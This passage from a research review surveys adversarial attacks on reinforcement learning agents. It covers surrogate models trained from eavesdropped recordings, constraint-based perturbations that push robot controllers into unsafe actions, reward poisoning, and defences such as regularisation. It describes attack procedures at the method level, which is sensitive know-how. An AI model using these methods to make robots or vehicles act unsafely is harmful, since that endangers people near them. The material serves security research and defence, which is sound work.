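Here yᵢ and zᵢ are the labels for the two models, and c is an unknown constant that allows the gradients to differ in length. Length does not affect the attack, because both versions of the fast gradient method use only the gradient's direction.

In the two-pixel example, a surrogate might predict x₁ − x₂ rather than the robot's action. The attacker would still darken the first pixel and brighten the second to lower this prediction, so the L∞ perturbation would be the same as one computed on the robot itself. But if the surrogate predicted x₁ + x₂, the attacker would darken both pixels and *raise* the robot's preference for right by 0.1.

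*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) supports part of this argument. In tests on classifiers of handwritten digits, perturbations computed on two models were more similar when the models' gradients were more closely aligned. But all of those classifiers did the same task, so the results don't show that related tasks produce similar gradients.

### The experiment

Inkawhich and colleagues trained DQN and PPO agents on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. They perturbed every observation and recorded each agent's average total reward over 10 episodes. They repeated this for five values of ε, using both versions of the fast gradient method and an iterative method.

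Inkawhich and colleagues treated perturbations from a baseline agent, trained in the target's own game, as an upper bound on what an eavesdropper could achieve. If an attacked agent scored no higher than a policy that acts at random, its training was no longer helping it.

Before the main experiment, Inkawhich and colleagues added uniform random noise to the observations. Even a small amount considerably reduced the scores of ordinary agents. Atari images contain no natural noise or changes in lighting, and they suggest that the agents had therefore overfitted to perfectly clean images.

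A perturbation from a surrogate might do harm just by being noise, so Inkawhich and colleagues attacked only agents that had trained with random noise in their observations. These agents tolerated noise better than agents trained without it and played almost as well on clean images. If their scores fell under attack, transfer from the surrogate was a more likely cause.

### How the surrogates compared

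| Surrogate | Signals recorded | Harm compared with the baseline agent's perturbations | Explanation given by Inkawhich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | Observations and actions | Similar in all four games | It is the most direct stand-in for the policy |
| Value model | Observations and rewards | Generally needed a larger ε for the same harm | Exact values are hard to predict from sparse, variable rewards |
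| Next-state model | Observations | Generally less, but about the same in Breakout | It learns only a noisy version of the policy, with less noise in Breakout |

The result for imitation models matters most for security because an attacker who had only eavesdropped did about as much harm as one who could practise in the target's game. This held for agents trained with two quite different algorithms.

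The explanation for Breakout is less convincing. Inkawhich and colleagues contrast its predictable frames with those of games that contain things outside the agent's control, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong. But that paddle follows programmed rules, so it may be predictable too, and Breakout also contains a ball that the agent doesn't directly control. Breakout may instead differ in how much of the movement on screen comes from the agent's own actions. Researchers could test this by ranking other games on that measure before attacking them. Inkawhich and colleagues offered their explanation after seeing the results, and one exceptional game is not enough to confirm it.

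The iterative method did surprisingly badly against the target agents compared with the single-step method. It takes several small steps, recalculates the gradient after each, and adds part of the previous direction to the new one. This usually produces a stronger attack on the model used to compute it. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the extra steps tailor the perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. Even a baseline agent has such peculiarities, because each agent gathers its own training data as it plays.

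### Attacking only at critical moments

The attacks so far changed every observation, which makes them easier to detect. Lin and colleagues found that a well-timed attack could reduce the reward as much while changing only a quarter as many observations, but their attacker had full access to the agent. Inkawhich and colleagues tested a version for an SRA eavesdropper. The eavesdropper predicts the result of each possible action and attacks when the predicted values differ widely.

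They ran it for 30,000 steps, about half an hour of play at 15 decisions per second, and compared three attacks:

| Attack | How it chose the moment | Model used to compute perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Snooping attack | Next-state and value models | Imitation model |
| Random timing | At random | Imitation model |
| Lin and colleagues' method | Preferences of a baseline agent | Baseline agent |

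The snooping attack did markedly better than random timing. Since both used the same imitation model, the improvement must have come from choosing when to attack. The snooping attack did worse than Lin and colleagues' method, but the two differ in both the timing and the source of the perturbations, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse the snooping attack's timing was.

Inkawhich and colleagues blame the value model's unreliable predictions. It may also have mattered that the rule ignores the immediate reward, but they did not test the two explanations separately. They expect timing to help most in games like Pong, where critical moments stand out.

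A more ambitious attacker might try to steer the agent to a chosen state. Lin and colleagues did this by using a model that predicts future frames to compare 2,000 action sequences and find one that led there. They then perturbed the observations to make the agent follow that sequence, replanning after each step, and succeeded more than 70% of the time. An eavesdropper who recorded actions could train a similar prediction model. But Lin and colleagues computed the perturbations on the agent's own network, which an eavesdropper doesn't have, and forcing a particular action is harder than causing an arbitrary mistake.

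### Comparing the models' use of the image

To see whether the surrogates used the same parts of the image as the agent, Inkawhich and colleagues made *saliency maps*, which highlight the areas that most affect a model's output. In an example from Seaquest, the baseline agent's map was very similar to the target's, and the imitation model's map was the most similar of the three surrogates'. The value model relied more on objects around the submarine. The next-state model had to track everything that moved, including things that mattered to the agent's decisions, such as the submarine, fish and divers.

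Under the L2 limit, the imitation and value models' perturbations of a Pong image looked much like the baseline agent's. The next-state model's perturbation also affected the ball and paddles but was more spread out.

These pictures fit the hypothesis about similar gradients, but they are weak evidence for it because they are a few examples compared by eye. Inkawhich and colleagues trained the target agents themselves, so they could have measured how closely each surrogate's gradients matched the target's and checked whether closer matches did more harm, but they don't report doing so.

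### Could random noise have done as much?

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues ran a similar test in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019) and reached a less alarming conclusion. Their attacker also had no access to the environment. It recorded 500 episodes and trained a network to predict the agent's next action from recent observations and actions. For DQN agents, the predictions were 97% accurate in Pong and 86% in Space Invaders.

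Zhao and colleagues then compared perturbations computed on this network with random noise of the same L2 size. The perturbations reduced scores no more than the noise did. In CartPole, they changed the agent's action more often than noise did, but the agent lost no more reward. Zhao and colleagues note that a single wrong action seldom does serious damage.

The two studies are compatible, because Zhao and colleagues don't report training their agents to tolerate noise. If random noise already ruins an agent's play, a carefully chosen perturbation can't do much more harm. Their result supports the decision to use noise-hardened agents, but doesn't show that an imitation model would be useless against one.

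Zhao and colleagues' attacker was also more restricted, because it could change only the newest of the four frames in an Atari observation, whereas Inkawhich and colleagues computed each perturbation for all four. An attacker on the network could perturb all four if the vehicle sent them all each time, but not if the server stored the earlier ones.

Random noise is not always so harmful. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019) attacked a DQN agent in the driving simulator TORCS. Adding the same random pattern to every frame was ineffective, but perturbations based on estimates of the agent's gradients greatly reduced its reward.

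Xiao and colleagues also found that perturbations from an imitation surrogate did more harm than those from a separately trained agent. This agrees with the strong results for imitation on Atari, but their attacker had much better information. For each observation, the attacker obtained the target's estimated value for every action, which shows how close the alternatives were, while an eavesdropper sees only the action the agent took.

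### How far to trust the Atari results

Inkawhich and colleagues published their results as curves, not tables, so it is easier to rank the attacks than to measure exactly how much each one reduced the agent's reward. Whether two attacks "roughly match" also depends on how much the scores vary by chance, and Inkawhich and colleagues averaged over 10 episodes. Zhao and colleagues used 20 runs and still found large variation, partly because an attack does less damage if it begins when the agent is far from danger. Small differences between surrogates may therefore mean little, although the strong performance of imitation models in all four games is less likely to be due to chance.

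The choice of perturbation may also have led Inkawhich and colleagues to understate the harm some surrogates could do. They did not test perturbations limited by the total amount of change, which allow large changes to a few pixels. Huang and colleagues had found that these transferred particularly well, in most cases doing almost as much harm when computed on an agent trained with a different algorithm as when computed on the target.

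Zhao and colleagues also found that their attack became less effective over time. They suggest that the misled agent was entering situations missing from the recording. Averages over whole episodes would hide this decline.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a surrogate to predict an agent's next 10 actions, then altered a single observation to change a particular action several steps later. The perturbations worked to some extent on agents trained with different algorithms from the one the surrogate had learned to predict. Success rates varied widely with the game and algorithm, and exceeded 70% for all agents only when ε was above 0.7. If brightness ran from 0 to 1, a change that large would overwhelm the picture. Changing one action often had little effect on the final score, but in a vehicle one wrong action at a critical moment could cause a crash.

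### Does the attacker need to know the agent's goal?

Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that an adversary can attack an agent effectively without knowing what it is trying to do. Their example is the next-state model, which is trained without rewards or actions, yet attacks using it still fool the agent. In Breakout, these attacks did about as much harm as those using the baseline agent, which had learned from the game's rewards. They were weaker in the other three games, so the next-state model on its own fully supports the claim only in Breakout.

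The imitation model, which also learns without rewards, is better evidence because it did well in all four games. A trained agent usually chooses good actions, so an attacker can expect to do harm by changing them, whatever the agent's goal is. For the same reason, an attacker can delay the corridor robot by making it turn around, without knowing where it is going. The Breakout result suggests that an attacker can sometimes do without the recorded actions either.

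Not knowing the goal would still limit the attacker. Without seeing the rewards, they might not know whether the attack was working or how large ε needed to be. They also couldn't use a value model to choose the best moments to attack, or steer the agent towards an outcome that its owner particularly wanted to avoid.

### Transfer between models trained for different tasks

Inkawhich and colleagues describe their work as among the first to show transfer between models with very different training objectives. Researchers already knew of some transfer between tasks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, lists it as a category and gives the example of transfer between models that outline objects in an image and models that detect them. The newer idea was to deliberately train a surrogate for a different task because the attacker lacked the data to copy the agent.

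Later work on image models suggests that such transfer is far from guaranteed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared models trained to classify labelled images, match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise. Adversarial examples made for one kind of model hardly transferred to the others.

To investigate why, Li and colleagues made images that contained only the faint, noise-like patterns that classifiers use but people can't interpret. They trained all four kinds of model on these images, then tested how well a simple classifier could use what each had learned. On a standard set of small photographs, the worst of the four reached 31% of the accuracy it achieved after training on normal images. With patterns that people can recognise, the worst reached 79%. Li and colleagues conclude that the faint patterns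 are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

This could explain why imitation models, which learn to choose actions as the agent does, outperformed next-state models. But the comparison is inexact, because three of the four methods in Li and colleagues' study used no labels, so their training did not depend on the classifier's task. A next-state model does learn about the agent's decisions indirectly, from the movement they cause. The next-state model's success in Breakout shows that attacks can transfer between models with very different objectives, but Li and colleagues' results are a reason not to expect this in general.

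By contrast, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) raises the possibility that a related task is sometimes unnecessary. Korkmaz took a single observation from one Atari game and found the pattern of changes that most easily altered the agent's action. Korkmaz then added this fixed pattern to every observation in a different game, at a size where random patterns did little harm. In several cases the pattern still substantially reduced the agent's reward. Some agents trained to resist perturbations were sensitive to the same patterns as ordinary agents.

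Atari agents may therefore share weaknesses that have little to do with the game they play. Inkawhich and colleagues trained each surrogate on recordings of the game it would attack, so they can't tell how much of the harm came from these shared weaknesses and how much from training on a related task. An imitation model trained on a different game would be a useful control. If its perturbations did nearly as much harm, an attacker might not need to eavesdrop on the target.

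## Do attacks built from recorded behaviour work on newer controllers and robots?

Attacks on the Atari agents could only lower their scores, but an attack on a robot can also make it break a safety rule, which may matter more to its owner. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, by Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), tested whether recordings of safe behaviour are enough to make a controller behave unsafely.

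The target controllers had learned by *safe reinforcement learning*, which adds a second signal to the reward. Each unsafe step has a cost, and training looks for the policy π that

maximises J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r is the expected return, J_c is the expected discounted cost, and d is a limit the owner sets.

Suppose the corridor robot could also make a fast move that covers two cells, which its owner forbids because people use the corridor. A fast move from cell 2 would complete the delivery and earn 10, while the permitted moves are worth only 8. The owner therefore gives each fast move a cost of 1, and the robot learns to avoid them. If an attacker tricked the robot into a fast move, it would break the safety rule and earn more reward.

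### Three models from 20 recorded episodes

For each target, Fan and colleagues gave the attacker 20 episodes of safe behaviour, with observations and actions but no rewards or costs. In four of their five simulated tasks, this came to 6,000 steps, about a thousandth of what Inkawhich and colleagues used for Atari. The attacker trains its own agent, called the learner, in a matching environment with task rewards, and never queries the target.

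The attacker trains three models:

- The *constraint model* learns to output −1 for observations from the recordings and +1 for observations from the learner. A high score means that a safe controller would probably not be there.
- The *surrogate policy* is the learner itself. It trains to earn the task reward while avoiding observations with high scores, which makes it behave more like the recorded controller.
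- The *dynamics model* is an action-conditioned next-state model, trained on the recordings alone.

The constraint model has to infer what is unsafe from differences between the learner's behaviour and the recorded robot's. In the corridor, a learner trying to maximise reward would try fast moves, which the recorded robot never makes. If the observations included speed, the constraint model would learn to give high speeds a high score. It might also penalise harmless differences, such as the learner's clumsiness.

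At each step of the attack, the attacker does the following:

1. Add a candidate perturbation δ to the observation o and compute the surrogate's action.
2. Give that action and the unaltered observation to the dynamics model, which predicts the next observation.
3. Score the prediction with the constraint model.
4. Adjust δ to raise the score, changing no measurement by more than ε. Repeat 25 times.
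5. Send o + δ to the target.

With π̂ for the surrogate, f for the dynamics model and ĉ for the constraint model, the attacker is trying to maximise

ĉ(f(o, π̂(o + δ)))

The dynamics model receives the true observation because a perturbation changes what the agent observes but not the robot's actual state. An SRA eavesdropper can also link a next-state model to a model that scores states, but only to choose *when* to attack. This attack uses the same kind of chain to choose the perturbation itself, which pushes the target towards a dangerous situation and not just away from its usual action.

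### Results in simulation

Fan and colleagues attacked one controller in each of five simulated tasks, at three perturbation sizes. The attack caused a higher average cost than random noise in 12 of the 15 conditions. Random noise is a fairly weak comparison, but it was the only other method tested that had the same access to the target. More impressively, in 7 of those 12 conditions the attack also beat two attacks that used the target's own estimates of future reward and cost.

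The table gives the average cost per episode for four tasks at ε = 0.10. Episodes last up to 300 steps, and each step adds at most 1 to the cost. In the Circle tasks, the vehicle must not cross a boundary at the side. In the Run tasks, it must stay in a corridor and below a speed limit. For the last column, the attacker kept the constraint and dynamics models but replaced the surrogate with the target's own network.

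| Task | No attack | Random noise | Attack using the surrogate | Attack using the target's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
| CarRun | 0.1 | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| DroneCircle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| DroneRun | 0.0 | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

In CarCircle, the attack worked almost as well with a surrogate as with the target's own network, but in DroneRun it did only half as much harm as random noise. The constraint and dynamics models worked very well in DroneRun with the target's network, so the surrogate caused the poor result. The attack also did less harm than noise at ε = 0.05 in both Run tasks, but at ε = 0.20 it raised the cost to about 256 in each, so the vehicle was breaking a rule most of the time.

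To check whether the constraint model mattered, Fan and colleagues retrained it with shuffled labels, so that it could no longer tell safe recordings from the learner's behaviour. When the attack used the target's network instead of the surrogate, shuffling the labels lowered the cost from 100.7 to 52.8 in CarCircle and from 267.1 to 83.9 in DroneRun.

An owner who monitored only the reward could miss some of these failures. In the fifth task, the driving simulator MetaDrive, the average reward was between 247 and 256 under attack and 256.5 normally, while the number of speeding steps per episode rose from almost none to as many as 12. In DroneRun, larger perturbations increased both the cost, from 9 to 256, and the reward, from 829 to 964. The reward was still below the 1,137 earned without an attack, so a careful owner might have noticed a problem.

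Total cost can also be misleading, because a crash ends the episode and costs stop accumulating. As ε rose from 0.01 to 0.20 in DroneCircle, the cost per step almost tripled, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. Total cost fell at the larger values of ε, even though the attack was doing more harm.

### Recordings of a different controller

The attacker may not need to record the target at all. Fan and colleagues trained several controllers independently for the same tasks, then used recordings of one to attack another. Across 33 conditions, these attacks caused a median of 1.03 times the cost caused by attacks built from the target's own recordings. A public dataset of safe driving could therefore be as useful to this attacker as days of eavesdropping, at least if it covers the same task and kind of vehicle. Fan and colleagues did not test recordings from other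 tasks or from vehicles with different dynamics.

The same experiment suggests that the main results somewhat overstate how well the attack works. The attack beat random noise in only 19 of the 33 conditions when it was built from the target's own recordings, compared with 25 when it was built from another controller's.

Many of the failures were in CarRun, where safe controllers rarely break a rule. The constraint model failed when it learned from the targets' own recordings. Using each of two controllers' recordings to attack the other fixed this in both cases, and in one of them the cost at ε = 0.10 rose from 0 to about 130. An attacker whose first set of recordings fails may therefore succeed with another, but they wouldn't know which set was better without trying the attack.

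### The attack on a physical robot

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. The robot handled its own sensors, but a workstation ran the policy, much as a remote server does in the vehicle example. An encoder compressed each camera image to 128 numbers, and the policy received these along with the robot's speed and turning rate.

Each run lasted up to 300 steps. The cost is the percentage of those steps on which the robot broke a limit on speed or turning, or was no longer driving because it had left the track. The table compares the attack with a simpler one designed only to change the action as much as possible. All perturbations had ε = 0.1.

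| Attack | Network used to compute perturbations | Runs that left the track | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Random noise | None | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Change the action | Surrogate | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Constraint-based attack | Surrogate | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Change the action | Target | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |
| Constraint-based attack | Target | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |

Half of the runs under the constraint-based attack with the surrogate left the track within about 93 steps. Five runs with random noise is a small sample, but all five stayed on the track, as did nine more at ε = 0.2, so the robot did not fail under just any disturbance. Fan and colleagues ran the tests in four sessions without alternating the attacks within each session. A change in the robot or the room could have affected some comparisons, but it is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 17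 of 19 runs leaving the track versus none.

The robot's movements were real, but the attacker had easier access than in the vehicle example. The attacker altered the 130 numbers after the encoder produced them, which would require breaking into the software between the camera and the policy. Fan and colleagues did not try to fool the camera, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could do the same by altering images in transit.

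### Which defences reduced the harm

Fan and colleagues repeated the attack on controllers that other researchers had hardened in various ways. *Adversarial training* exposes a controller to attacks while it learns. *Regularisation* here means penalising the controller during training if a small change in the observation would greatly change its action probabilities. The table gives the average cost at ε = 0.10 for some of the controllers.

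| Controller | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Trained against attacks that raise cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Trained with random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Most effective regularisation | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training made the controllers much more tolerant of random noise, but it gave little protection against this attack and made the attack more harmful in DroneRun. An owner who tested only with random noise would have overestimated how well the controllers could withstand the attack.

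The best regularised controller reduced the cost in CarCircle from 96.8 to 0.8. Even when the attacker used that controller's own network, the cost reached only 7.5, so the controller was hard to mislead as well as hard to copy. With two other forms of regularisation, the cost was 31.3 and 56.1. Regularisation also made some controllers perform worse. In DroneRun, the reward without an attack fell from 1,137 to 553, and one regularised controller earned so little reward that Fan and colleagues left it out.

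An owner might instead spoil the recordings before releasing them. Fan and colleagues added noise to the observations or actions, or replaced a quarter or half of the episodes with random behaviour. The effect was erratic, with the cost the attack caused ranging from 0.71 to 1.25 times its usual level in CarCircle and from 0.16 to 25 times in DroneRun. Some spoiled recordings therefore made the attack far more effective. Spoiling worked more consistently in DroneCircle, but it also made the recordings much less useful for training a legitimate copy. It wouldn't help against an eavesdropper who records the real signals.

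Cautious behaviour gave some protection. In CarRun, controllers trained with a different algorithm drove more slowly and had no violations under attack at ε of 0.10 or less. Their reward without an attack was 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the ordinary controller. At ε = 0.20 their costs were 29 to 68, far below the ordinary controller's 257.

### How much of this could an eavesdropper do?

An SA eavesdropper has the same kind of recordings, so it could train the dynamics model and use an imitation model as the surrogate policy. The constraint model is harder to replace because training it requires examples of how a less careful agent behaves in the same environment.

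In one experiment, Fan and colleagues replaced the constraint model with three simple measures of how far an observation is from those in the recordings, none of which requires a learner. At ε = 0.10, the best measure gave a cost of 62.6 in CarCircle, 32.3 in CarRun and 17.8 in DroneCircle. All three costs are well below those of the full attack, and in CarRun the measure did no better than random noise. These tests still used the surrogate policy from the matching environment, so they don't show what an attacker with only a recording could achieve.

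### Attacks that practise on the target

Other recent attacks learn from the target's reactions. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024), the attacker tries to make an agent perform a task of the attacker's choice. The attacker starts with recordings of the desired behaviour rather than of the target's normal behaviour.

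The method treats the attack itself as a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's "action" is the false observation ŝ that it shows the target, and the target becomes part of the attacker's environment. With π for the target's policy, the dynamics the attacker faces are

P̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a)

The target chooses an action based on the false observation, and the environment then responds to that action from its true state. The attacker can learn which false observations work by trying them, without seeing the target's network. The attacker uses a method related to GAIL, an imitation method, but the false observations have to make the target itself, rather than a copy, behave as in the recordings.

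Yamabe and colleagues tested an attack built from recorded behaviour on a simulated robot arm, using ten tasks in opposing pairs. For example, the attack tried to make an arm trained to open a window close it instead. With 20 recorded episodes, the attack scored 3,962 points for closing the window, compared with 4,543 for an arm trained to close it and 947 under random noise. In four of the ten tasks, the attack scored over 85% of what an arm trained for the task would. It scored only 566 when making an arm trained to close the window open it, compared with 4,508 for an arm trained to open it, probably because the movements the attacker wanted were too different from the target's own.

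A version of the attack with access only to observations did almost as well. Yamabe and colleagues call it "no-box", but it requires more access than the S threat model allows. The target has to run during the attacker's training and react to false observations, whereas an eavesdropper only watches normal operation. Yamabe and colleagues also report that this type of attack is less effective on images.

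Their defence results agree with those of Fan and colleagues. Adversarial training barely reduced the window-closing attack, while regularisation cut the attack's reward from 4,505 to 485. Their version of regularisation applies the penalty most strongly at the start of an episode, because an early mistake affects everything that follows. Agents trained this way earned on average 28.2% more reward in their normal tasks than agents trained with a constant penalty. But it gave no protection in the drawer-closing test, where the constant penalty stopped the attack almost completely.

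This kind of practice also works against image-based controllers. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attacked them using a *world model*, which predicts images and rewards, and a *shadow value function*, which estimates the target's future reward under attack. A third network learns to produce perturbations that lower this estimate while keeping the images realistic. The attack reduced a simulated running robot's reward from 859 to 1.6 while changing pixels by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. In Pong, the average score fell from 21 to 3.

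The first two networks resemble an SRA eavesdropper's next-state and value models, but they are trained very differently. On the simulated robots, the attacker needed 160,000 steps in the environment and 800,000 queries to the target for training, and no queries after that. Huang, Jin and colleagues found that removing the world model left the attack about as strong but raised the environment steps to 800,000, so the world model's main benefit was to reduce the steps needed for training.

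Another test is more relevant to eavesdropping because the shadow value function learned only from unaltered images, as an eavesdropper's would from a recording of normal operation. The attack reduced a walking robot's reward from 944 to 118, compared with 36 under the full attack. However, its perturbation network still learned from the target's responses to false images, which an eavesdropper can't obtain.

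### Why results on transfer disagree

An attacker who can't practise on the target has to build the attack on a substitute and rely on it transferring, and recent results differ on how well that works. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that perturbations often lose much of their effect when the attacker computes them on a substitute policy. The substitutes were agents trained separately in the same game, with different algorithms and network designs from the target's.

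They also propose a method, AAT, that chooses each perturbation based on recent observations, actions and earlier perturbations. It uses 40,000 recorded attacks on substitutes to learn which perturbations reduce later rewards most. The table gives the average scores of DQN targets.

| Game | No attack | Fast gradient, target's network | Fast gradient, substitute | AAT, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
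| Breakout | 356 | 34 | 118 | 28 |
| Pong | 19.8 | −20.3 | 18.4 | −18.3 |
| Chopper Command | 3,556 | 401 | 2,015 | 569 |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. In Breakout, the fast gradient attack removed two-thirds of the score when it used a substitute network, but He and colleagues count this as poor transfer because the attack did much more harm with the target's own network. Fan and colleagues' main comparison was with random noise, which is easier to beat. In more favourable accounts, the test is often only whether an attack still works on another model. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) reports that a single perturbation computed on one detector of malicious network traffic also helped attacks get past others. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats transfer between algorithms as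 a sign of pervasive weakness.

The choice of measure can't explain the result in Pong, where the fast gradient attack with a surrogate had almost no effect. Inkawhich and colleagues used surrogates closer to the target: baseline agents with the target's algorithm and design, and imitation models trained on its choices. Imitation models also worked better as surrogates than separately trained agents in Xiao and colleagues' tests. The tests by He and colleagues did not include a surrogate trained on recordings of the target, so they are weak evidence against snooping with an imitation model.

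The attack's objective seems to matter at least as much as the surrogate. Fan and colleagues tested two kinds of attack on the physical robot with the same surrogate. Using the surrogate instead of the target's network reduced the cost by 49 percentage points for the attack that only tried to change the action, and by 17 for the constraint-based attack. The 17-point drop is small enough to be due to chance with so few runs. One possible reason is that the first attack exploits whatever the surrogate is most sensitive to, which may be peculiar to that network, while the second looks for actions with dangerous consequences, which are the same for both networks.

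The results for AAT fit this explanation. AAT also took later consequences into account, and it succeeded in Pong with a separately trained substitute. In further tests, He and colleagues found that its performance hardly depended on which substitutes they used. Similarly, Yamabe and colleagues found that their attack, which learned from whole episodes without the target's network, did better than one that had the network but treated each step in isolation.

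The constraint-based attack's failure in DroneRun shows that a better objective can't always make up for a poor surrogate. Fan and colleagues could diagnose the failure because they had the target's network and could measure the true cost. An eavesdropper lacks both, and might not find out that the surrogate was poor until the attack had begun.

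## How does overhearing rewards differ from tampering with them?

An attacker with access to the reward signal might read it or change it. Changing it is reward tampering, which researchers call *reward poisoning* when an agent learns from the altered rewards. The two attacks do different kinds of harm, so they need different measures.

Let D be the data an agent learns from, and A(D) the policy that its learning algorithm produces. A tamperer adds an amount δₜ to the reward at each step,

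r̃ₜ = rₜ + δₜ

which turns the data into D̃. The owner still cares about the original rewards, so the harm is the fall in the true expected return, J:

harm = J(A(D)) − J(A(D̃))

An eavesdropper leaves the data alone, so by this measure they do no harm, however much they overhear. Reward privacy depends instead on how well they can estimate the reward function R from a recording. One definition is that R has privacy level L if no method gives the eavesdropper a good enough estimate R̂ more often than one time in L:

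P(R̂ is close enough to R) ≤ 1/L

Suppose a tamperer changes the corridor robot's reward for entering cell 4 from 10 to −20 during training. A robot that never enters cell 4 has a return of −10, which is better than −20, so the robot learns never to deliver. Its true return from cell 1 falls from 6.2 to −10, a harm of 16.2.

The harm from tampering depends on whether it changes the policy, and even a large cut in the reward may not do so. If the tamperer cut the delivery reward by 19, from 10 to −9, the robot would still deliver rather than move forever. If the cut were 21, taking the reward to −11, the robot would stop delivering.

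An eavesdropper who reads the reward of 10 as the robot enters cell 4 learns the robot's destination without changing its behavior. Before that, a random guess among the four cells would have been right 25% of the time.

### Detection, recovery and remedies

A tamperer can change what the agent learns only while it is still learning, because a finished policy doesn't use rewards. Altering rewards later could still mislead an owner who monitors them. An eavesdropper can read rewards whenever the owner transmits them.

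Tampering also leaves evidence. The altered rewards differ from the ones the environment sent, and the robot may visibly stop delivering. An owner who kept a clean copy of the data can compare it with the altered data and retrain the robot, though retraining won't undo past accidents. Listening leaves no trace in the data, and the owner can't make an eavesdropper forget what they heard. At best, the owner can make the information out of date, for example by moving the delivery point.

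The victims may differ too. Tampering with rewards endangers whoever relies on the agent, such as the passengers in a self-driving car. Even if the agent works perfectly, an eavesdropper can harm the people its rewards describe, such as a patient whose recovery determines the reward.

| | Tampering with rewards | Overhearing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| When it works | While the agent learns | Whenever the owner transmits rewards |
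| Effect on the policy | May change it | None |
| Evidence | Altered data, strange behaviour | None in the data |
| Recovery | Retrain on clean data | Change the secret, if possible |
| Authentication | Exposes altered messages | No protection |
| Learning that tolerates false rewards | Limits the harm | No protection |

*Authentication* attaches to each message a code that only someone with a secret key can compute. The receiver can then reject a reward that someone altered on the way, but an eavesdropper can still read the reward unless the owner also encrypts it. A learning algorithm that tolerates false rewards might ignore the −20, but it wouldn't stop an eavesdropper from reading the 10.

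*Robust and differentially private stochastic linear bandits* (2023) treats resistance to tampering and privacy as separate requirements for one learning method. The method has to withstand an adversary who changes a constant fraction of the rewards in each batch. It also has to be differentially private, which means that similar inputs give nearly the same distribution of outputs, so the outputs reveal little about individual rewards. If the learner adds this protection only after receiving the rewards, someone can still read them in transit.

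### How listening can help a tamperer

Although the attacks differ, one can prepare for the other. Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, describe an attacker who sits between the environment and the agent and wants the agent to learn a particular policy π̄. The attacker can alter both the rewards and the next states in the training data. If they alter only the rewards, their problem is to

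minimise Σ (r̄(s, a) − r(s, a))²

such that Q̄(s, π̄(s)) ≥ Q̄(s, a) + m for every state s and every other action a.

Here r̄ is the altered reward, Q̄ is the action value under the altered rewards and the attacker's chosen policy, and m is a safety margin. The attacker looks for the smallest changes to the rewards that make the chosen policy clearly the best, and doesn't need to know which learning algorithm the agent uses.

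They do need the environment dynamics, because action values depend on where each action leads. Li and colleagues point out that most earlier attacks assumed this knowledge. Their attacker estimates the dynamics from the transitions it intercepts. It must also know which next states each action can lead to, which they suggest it could learn by watching the agent before or during the attack.

The corridor shows how much this knowledge can help an attacker. An attacker who knew only about the delivery reward would have to cut it by more than 20, but one who knew that moving left in cell 1 leaves the robot in place could instead raise the reward for that move from −1 to 1.5. A robot that pushed against the wall forever would then have a return of 1.5/(1 − 0.9) = 15. The table gives the action values for a robot that has learned to do this.

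| Cell | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10.25 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 8.23 |
| 3 | 10.25 | 10 |

Moving left is now better everywhere, so even a robot next to its destination would turn back. The attacker changed one reward by 2.5 instead of more than 20, which reduced the squared change from over 400 to 6.25. An owner who checked the rewards by hand might still question why hitting a wall earns a positive reward.

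The attacker could learn what a left move does from a recording of the robot during training, when the robot still tries both moves, but not from a recording made after training.

### Searching in front of an eavesdropper

Overheard rewards can also defeat an agent's attempts to hide its aims. An outsider can often see what an agent does but not how well it turns out. Tsitsiklis, Xu and Xu (2018), in *Private Sequential Learning*, studied how much this protects a learner. In one of their examples, a firm tests prices before launching a product. A competitor can learn the test prices by joining the market survey but doesn't see the overall response.

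In their model, the learner looks for a target number between 0 and 1. It queries one value at a time, and each response indicates whether the target is at least that large. The eavesdropper sees every query but no responses, and knows the learner's method but not any random choices the learner makes.

For example, suppose the corridor has 16 cells and the robot doesn't know which one is its destination. It can ask whether the destination is in a given cell or further right. The quickest method is *binary search*, which halves the remaining cells with each query. If the destination is cell 11, the search goes as follows:

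| Query | Response | What the next query reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 9 or further right? | Yes | The search moves right, so the response was yes |
| Cell 13 or further right? | No | The search moves left, so the response was no |
| Cell 11 or further right? | Yes | The search moves right, so the response was yes |
| Cell 12 or further right? | No | There is no next query |

Hiding the responses protects almost nothing, because the eavesdropper can work out every response except the last and so knows that the destination is cell 11 or 12.

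At the other extreme, the robot could ask about every cell from 2 to 16 in order. These 15 queries would be the same for any destination, so they would reveal nothing, but the robot would lose the speed of binary search.

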